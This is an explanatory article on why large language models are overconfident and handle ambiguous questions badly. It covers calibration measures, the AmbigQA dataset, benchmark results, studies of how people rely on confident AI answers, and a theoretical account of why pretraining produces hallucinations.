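# Why large language models are overconfident and handle ambiguity badly, and what training them to express uncertainty has shown

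## What overconfidence and ambiguity mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which piece of text comes next. Companies train such models further to make assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model is overconfident when its confidence, over many answers, is higher than its accuracy. It may, for example, state a wrong date as firmly as a right one. A model handles ambiguity badly when it answers one meaning of a question without mentioning the others. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. A model may name only one of the actresses. The two faults are easy to confuse, but a model can have either without the other. It may accurately judge how likely each fact is to be true and still guess at what the user meant.

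### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage rewards something different. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training shifts probability toward the token that actually followed. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

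Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers pair example prompts with the responses the model should give, then train on those pairs with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, which rewards the model for imitating the example responses token by token.

In preference training, people or a model acting as judge compare two whole responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its responses higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Preference training rewards whatever the judges liked, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style.

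In the last stage, a program replaces the judge. The model works through a maths problem or a factual question, and the program checks its final answer against a reference answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard reward as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Papers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR); a plainer name is correctness-only reinforcement learning.

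Few current models go through these stages once each, in that order. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022 with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and then RLHF. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning early, returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round that mixed checkable problems with preference rewards. Developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning. When a study finds "instruction-tuned" models more overconfident than base models, the tuned models may have gone through any mixture of the later stages, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them increased the overconfidence.

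### Three things called confidence

Token probability measures confidence directly from the probabilities a model calculates. If a question offers options A to D and the model assigns 0.8 to the token "B", its confidence in B is 0.8. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of the tokens, so four tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.66. Length alone therefore lowers the score, and some researchers correct for it. Probability is also split between different wordings, such as "1969" and "in July 1969", that may both be right answers to the same question.

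*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures a model's confidence by sampling. The researchers asked the model each question ten times with some randomness, and counted how many of the ten answers matched the one it gave without randomness. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates how widely the probability is spread across the groups. Papers often call the result of either method the model's internal or intrinsic confidence.

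Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the figure or phrase a model gives to express how sure it is of its answer, such as "90%" or 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Many commercial systems do not show token probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only number a user can get.

A model's wording conveys how confident it sounds even when no one asks for its confidence. "The treaty dates from 1648" and "I think the treaty dates from 1648" give the same date, but the second sounds less certain. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this firmness of wording "assertiveness" and scores it with a specially trained model. Researchers can also assign numbers to phrases. A prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) sets "almost certain" at 0.92, "likely" at 0.71 and "about even" at 0.51, and instructs the model to pick the phrase that fits its internal confidence.

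These three need not agree. A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and none of the usual training stages compares that figure with the probability behind the answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They then compared each rating with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual answers, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Part of the reason is that instruction-tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one option and also report a high number almost every time, which leaves little variation to correlate.

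Token probability is a misleading measure of confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model writes its final answer, so the probability of repeating that conclusion is high even when the steps were weak. Damani and colleagues found answer probabilities inflated for this reason.

Hedging phrases are no more reliable a guide to a model's confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for a model using "perhaps" consistently but with its own meaning. For each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they averaged the model's internal confidence across all sentences containing a given phrase, measuring confidence by whether repeated samples contradicted the sentence. Different phrases had similar averages, and these averages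 changed from one dataset to another. Much of the apparent stability in how phrases ranked by confidence came from counting "no hedge at all" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation between datasets for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be right. This definition applies to any of the three kinds of confidence once it is expressed as a number.

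In a hypothetical test of ten questions, a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right. It gives the other five at 60% confidence and gets two right. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, commonly ten groups, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

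ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

This example has two groups of five. The gaps are 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and their average, the ECE, is 0.25. The ECE equals the overall overconfidence only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups. A model that was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other could have an average confidence equal to its accuracy and still have a large ECE.

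The Brier score doesn't require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong; at 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers add up to 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.05, for a Brier score of 0.305.

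A model minimizes its expected penalty under this score by reporting the true chance that its answer is right, which makes the score useful in training as well as in testing. If that chance is p and the model reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of that expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules.

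AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The ten answers contain five right and five wrong, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, equal confidence in 12 and lower confidence in 4, so AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60.

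The differences between the measures show up if the ten answers stay fixed and only the reported confidence changes.

| Confidence reported for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) builds much of its argument on this difference between calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the studies it reviews, AUROC, which measures that ability, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25%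 of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct ones. A low ECE therefore doesn't prove that a model can abstain selectively.

An ECE is also hard to interpret without knowing which measure of confidence it uses. Earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probability disagreed about which was better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical. The result can also depend on the language. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the two about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability. In the models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited,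 average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same items.

### Uncertainty about the facts and about the question

All of these measures require judging whether each answer was right. If a question is ambiguous, that judgment depends on what the asker meant. Linguists call an expression ambiguous if it has two or more distinct denotations (things it could stand for). For a question, this means having two or more reasonable readings with different answers.

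Cole and colleagues separate two sources of doubt accordingly. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the facts once the reading is fixed. Denotational uncertainty is doubt about which reading the asker intended. They combine the two in one formula, which adds up over the possible readings:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question)

Suppose someone asks when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018. The American and British air dates differ. Assume that 60% of the people who ask mean the American programme and 40% the British one, and that a model knows both dates perfectly. Each P(answer | reading) is then 1, and the formula gives 0.6 for the American date and 0.4 for the British. A model that always gives the American date makes no factual errors, but 40% of its users get the wrong date for the programme they meant. Neither more knowledge nor better calibration would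 help them. The model already knows both dates, and it could say with perfect calibration that it is 60% sure of having given the date the user wants, while the same 40% still got the wrong one. If a grader accepts either date, the model scores 100% and the score doesn't show this failure. The model could serve every user by giving both dates, or by asking a clarifying question, which would add a turn to the conversation.

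Repeated sampling can produce the same split when a question has only one reading but the model is unsure of the fact, giving one date 60% of the time and another 40%. Here the remedy is to look the date up or admit the doubt. Most measures of uncertainty can't distinguish this case from ambiguity. Much of the literature calls uncertainty that comes from the input aleatoric, which includes ambiguity, and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reviews evidence that the usual measures mix the two. One proof it cites shows that measures based on agreement between samples are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Cole and colleagues nevertheless found that agreement between samples was the most reliable of the signals they tried for deciding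 when to abstain, on both ambiguous and clear questions. The results are compatible because disagreement between samples can indicate that an answer may be wrong without showing why.

One way to find out why a model is uncertain is to clarify the question and measure how far its uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B. Uncertainty fell by 37.1% on questions where its method had attributed the uncertainty to ambiguity, and by 24.3% where it had attributed it to gaps in knowledge. A larger fall for ambiguity was expected, but the two groups overlap a lot. The distinction matters to users because each kind of uncertainty needs different wording. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X".

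### AmbigQA, the standard test set

Most studies of ambiguous questions rely on one collection, *AmbigQA* (2020). Its 14,042 questions come from NQ-Open, a set of queries that people typed into Google. Such queries can be ambiguous by accident, because the people typing them don't know the answer and may not know that several exist. Annotators checked each question for multiple plausible answers and, where they found them, wrote a more specific version of the question for each one. For example, they rewrote "Where does the new fallout game take place?" as a question about *Fallout 76*, with the answer "Appalachia".

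The main finding was that over half of the questions are ambiguous, though the share varies across the dataset. Annotators recorded several answers for 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 items at random and found 575 labelled ambiguous, with about 4.3 specific versions each. They sorted the causes of ambiguity into types, including a missing time ("Who was the president?"), a name that several people share, and unclear scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle).

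The dataset supplies an answer for every reading, so researchers can simulate users who mean different things by the same question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) treats each listed answer as the one a particular user wants and checks whether the model reaches it for that user. This tests the situation in the 60/40 example, except that the dataset doesn't record how many people mean each reading, so a reading that almost nobody intends counts as much as the obvious one.

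Whether to label a question ambiguous is a matter of judgement. When Cole and colleagues tried to predict these labels from a model's outputs, their best method was right 58% of the time, while labelling every question "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. They suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous. Labels that reflect what human annotators found may also fit a particular model badly. For example, if a model has information about only one "national championship", it has only one way to interpret the phrase. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, use the term "perceived ambiguity" for ambiguity that depends on the model's own knowledge.

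## How overconfident current models are, and how readers respond

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared five models' stated confidence with their accuracy on 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning problems. To get problems whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they wrote a program that combined facts from the database Wikidata using rules of logic. For example, if A stands in some relation to B, the program could ask whether the reverse relation holds. The models answered and gave the probability that they were right, following a procedure that psychologists use with people.

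| Model | Answers right | Average stated confidence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |

Four of the five average confidence levels are above 90%, and they barely vary with ability. OpenAI's o1 answered correctly about twice as often as GPT-3.5, and its reported confidence was one percentage point higher. The gap between its confidence and accuracy is smaller only because it is more accurate.

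Within each model, the less confident answers were wrong more often, so the reported confidence was somewhat informative. But the informative differences fell within a narrow range at the top of the scale. According to the line Sun and colleagues fitted to the data, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when it reported 100% confidence and only about 54% of the time when it reported 90%. A user would probably take 90% to mean "almost certain", but on these yes-or-no problems, answers given with that confidence were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

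People judged their own accuracy better than the models did, though they were no better at the problems themselves. Participants recruited online got 66% right and estimated 70%. When they were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. The difference came at lower confidence levels. People reported a 50:50 chance for nearly 35% of their answers, and 54% of those answers were right.

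### Newer models on Humanity's Last Exam

All five of those models are now old. Figures for newer ones come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level for each question. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and calibration error. This error resembles ECE, but it is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

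When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, models answered less than 10% of its questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test, which was GPT-5 according to the University of Sydney (2026), answered 25.3% correctly and had a calibration error of 50%. The top entry in late 2026 has 54.8% correct and a calibration error of 39%.

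Some of this apparent progress may come from rising accuracy, which lowers the error even if a model never changes how it reports confidence. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an error of about 90 at 10% accuracy and about 45 at 55% accuracy. The last column below gives that figure for each model, for comparison. The names and scores of the four models from Kimi K2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of May 2026.

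| Model | Answers right | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second-highest entry, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Highest entry, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error was almost as large as if it had claimed certainty on every answer. Another entry with the same accuracy had an error of 20, so a model can be this accurate and still express its uncertainty far better. The late-2026 leader has a smaller error than GPT-5 had, but its error is closer to what it would be if the model always claimed certainty. On this test, models have become much more accurate, while overconfidence has decreased in some and hardly at all in others.

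The absolute numbers probably exaggerate how overconfident models are in everyday use. The organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had got wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse also estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the reference answers for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that is confident and right on such a question is scored as confident and wrong. The newest models are harder to judge. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy as 46.1% but does not list its calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and at that accuracy even a model that was always certain would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points.

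### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

A model can also show overconfidence without reporting a numerical confidence, by answering when it should have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to measure this. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer raises it, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the score on average only when the model has a more than 50% chance of being right.

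Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. This implies that it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, or roughly 86% of those it did not get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33, despite lower accuracy.

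Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right in September 2026, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. It attempted more questions and gained about as many wrong answers as right ones, so its net score didn't change.

The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still gets 79% right, with a net score of 67. That implies wrong answers on about 12% of questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a model can abstain without knowing much.

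A model can get a low rate by refusing too often, and one that declined every question would score 0%. The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so with so few wrong answers, it must have got no more than about two thirds of the questions right at the setting that produced its 4%. The figures don't show whether it lacked the other answers or withheld some that it had. The total number of wrong answers users see has fallen a great deal as models have learned more. But even with higher accuracy, models from different developers still differ enormously in how they handle questions they may not know the answer to.

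Chatbots fail in other ways on ordinary civic questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the responses to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four nations. A question about such a rule is ambiguous if the user doesn't name a nation, so a chatbot that claims one rule for the whole country both misses the ambiguity and gets the facts wrong. With only 22 questions, the benchmark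 is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the wording

Few users ask a chatbot for a percentage, so most can judge its confidence only from its wording. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) devised a score for how well that wording matches the model's own uncertainty. For each claim in a response, they compared two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the text alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. They used another model, Gemini Ultra, to estimate both.

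faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims

Suppose a model gives a birth year as 1961, and 8 of the 20 further answers give a different year. Its confidence is then 0.6. If it writes "1961", decisiveness is close to 1 and faithfulness is about 0.6. If it writes "probably 1961" and readers take that to mean 65%, faithfulness is 0.95. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time and states it flatly is perfectly faithful.

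Models differ in how often they are unsure, so the researchers averaged faithfulness within ten bands of confidence and gave each band equal weight. On this measure, a model that sounds certain about everything scores about 0.5. They tested two GPT and three Gemini models on factual questions, leaving out ambiguous ones. With an ordinary prompt, all five scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none hedged, even when their answers to the same question varied. Asking for hedges helped a little. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70 on one of the two question sets, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt included examples. Even then, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

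Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested the GPT-5 generation by a different standard, which compared how confident the wording was with whether the answer was right. They also doubted the older method of turning hedges into numbers, which researchers had checked on only 18 phrases. They collected human ratings of thousands of hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 17 for the older method run on GPT-5.

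By this standard, GPT-5-mini's ordinary wording had an ECE of 0.48 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain lowered its ECE to 0.34. With refusals counted as zero confidence, the instruction also raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81, the same as for the model's stated percentages. On easier questions that people had typed into Google, hedging had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.74 for stated percentages.

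Tao and colleagues present their result as a correction to the 2024 finding that prompting barely helps. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because Tao and colleagues compare a model's wording with its accuracy, while the 2024 study compares it with the model's consistency. A prompt can also make a model hedge more often, and so lower its average overconfidence, without giving any particular hedge a stable meaning. In their 2026 tests, described in the previous section, Liu and Cohan found that hedges from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still lacked stable meanings.

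### How people respond to confident answers

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often people act on firmly worded answers. The researchers first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer exam questions in five languages and attach an expression of certainty or doubt to each answer. On average across the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the smaller Llama model.

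They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain openings that expressed neither confidence nor doubt, which is how models usually write unless asked to hedge.

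GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers themselves do, but participants also gave Japanese hedges less weight, so counting hedges isn't enough to judge the risk to readers. Multiplying the error rate of strongly worded answers by the rate of reliance gives a rough estimate of how often a reader would accept a wrong answer from GPT-4o, which is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia. The participants also never saw the answers themselves, so they couldn't notice if one looked odd.

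In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues asked participants to answer a reasoning problem and state their confidence, then gave them a chance to revise both. Before revising, some saw a model's whole answer, some saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing the answers raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence, about 4 points at the start, grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence. Also showing the model's confidence did not significantly increase accuracy further.

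Among people whose initial confidence was below the median, seeing the model's answer and its confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. More confident participants hardly changed. When the model's stated confidence was 80% to 90%, its answers did not improve people's accuracy, but their overconfidence still rose by 13 to 16 points. They seem to have taken these figures at face value, although most of the models were much less accurate than their stated confidence in this range. The extra accuracy helps someone who only has to pick an answer, but someone deciding how much money to stake on it may lose more from the added confidence than they gain from the added accuracy.

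Priyadarshini (2026), in *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence*, reports an experiment in which incorrect AI advice made people less accurate but much more confident. The participants almost never admitted to being unsure.

People can learn how far to trust a model if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answer in each round adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, and that some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer. Its first experiment also suggested that people may miss subtler clues, such as an adviser contradicting itself.

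A confidence label might stand in for the missing feedback. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer had beneath it a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, source icons with matching language in the answer, or nothing. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

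The labels had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They were scarcely better at spotting errors on their own, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. The small effect beforehand is the more serious result, because readers who already know whether an answer is right don't need a confidence label. Trust fell most when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong.

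This experiment asked people for their impressions of a chatbot, while Sun and colleagues had people commit to their own answers, which may be why confidence figures mattered more in their study. Another possible reason is that people don't agree on what the figures mean. Eight users interviewed by Warren and colleagues variously explained "confidence" as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, and how closely it follows its source. Several switched between meanings within a single interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. One participant suggested marking the parts of an answer that need checking.

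## Why pretraining produces false statements and test scoring encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations, and that most tests then reward models for guessing when they should decline to answer. As an example of hallucination, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born.

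### Generating statements and judging them

During pretraining, a model learns from text whose statements aren't labeled true or false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce false statements even if every statement in its training data is true. Their proof links generating valid statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

For the judging task, they imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the model's verdict on an item is "valid" when it assigns the item a probability above 1/|E|, and "not valid" otherwise. The model's results on the test set a lower limit on how often it generates falsehoods:

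error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it judges wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V| ÷ |E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. δ (delta) measures one kind of miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's output above the cutoff with the share of the training text above it.

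If a person's birthday never appears in the data and only the 365 dates count as possible answers, one answer is valid and 364 are false. With no information about the birthday, the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies every date as "not valid". It misclassifies all the valid items and none of the false ones, for a misclassification rate of one half. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The formula gives a lower limit of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%, on the error rate. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, almost exactly the limit.

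The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test counts for only half of the misclassification rate. A false statement above the cutoff adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate but only half of 1/|E| to the misclassification rate. The only other statements that can be misclassified are valid ones below the cutoff. When δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. Little of that probability can be on valid statements, because there are |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on false statements.

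### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

The limit is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose 40% of real text lies above the cutoff but the model assigns that text only 30% of its total probability. Raising those probabilities by the same factor and lowering the others to compensate would make the real text more likely and so reduce the loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this adjustment. If a model is flexible enough to be adjusted this way, training will therefore keep reducing its loss until δ is close to zero.

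Calibration in this sense doesn't prevent falsehoods. In the birthday example, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which matches its chance of being right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But to produce text it has to pick a date, and the sentence it writes doesn't include that probability. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of text whose writers usually know the birthdays they mention. Its δ would be close to 1, which is large enough to cancel the limit.

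A small δ is also a much weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns a single cutoff. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. Base models can be better calibrated than a small δ requires. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training.

Since the limit applies only to calibrated models, falsehoods are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that it may be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence.

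### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 100 million examples give birthdays and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%. A base model should then give a false date for at least about 20% of birthday questions, provided that people come up in the questions in the same proportions as in the training data.

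Those 20 million birthdays matter because they indicate how many others are missing from the data, not because the model necessarily gets them wrong. A statistical method published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next draw from a source will be something new. The estimate is the share of draws so far that produced something seen only once. If a fifth of the butterflies in a naturalist's net are the only ones of their species caught so far, the next butterfly has about a one in five chance of belonging to a new species.

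The full result includes some allowances:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The limit holds with probability at least 99%. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. With 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum.

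Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in the data, including those that appear once. For everyone else, it picks a date at random or writes "I don't know" as often as the training text does. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the lower limit on errors by much.

The limit assumes that each question has one right answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. Many facts don't fit these assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a distinction from a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model could get a systematic fact right without having seen it, so the singleton rate is little help in predicting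 errors on systematic facts. The 2026 paper also reports simulations in which Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was new, and false statements changed as the theory predicts.

*Innovation* (2026) describes a stranger simplifying assumption in the 2024 paper, which counted as a fact anything that the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version instead classifies statements as valid or false, but still assumes that the training text contains no false ones. According to that version, error rates should be higher with real training data, which repeats many misconceptions.

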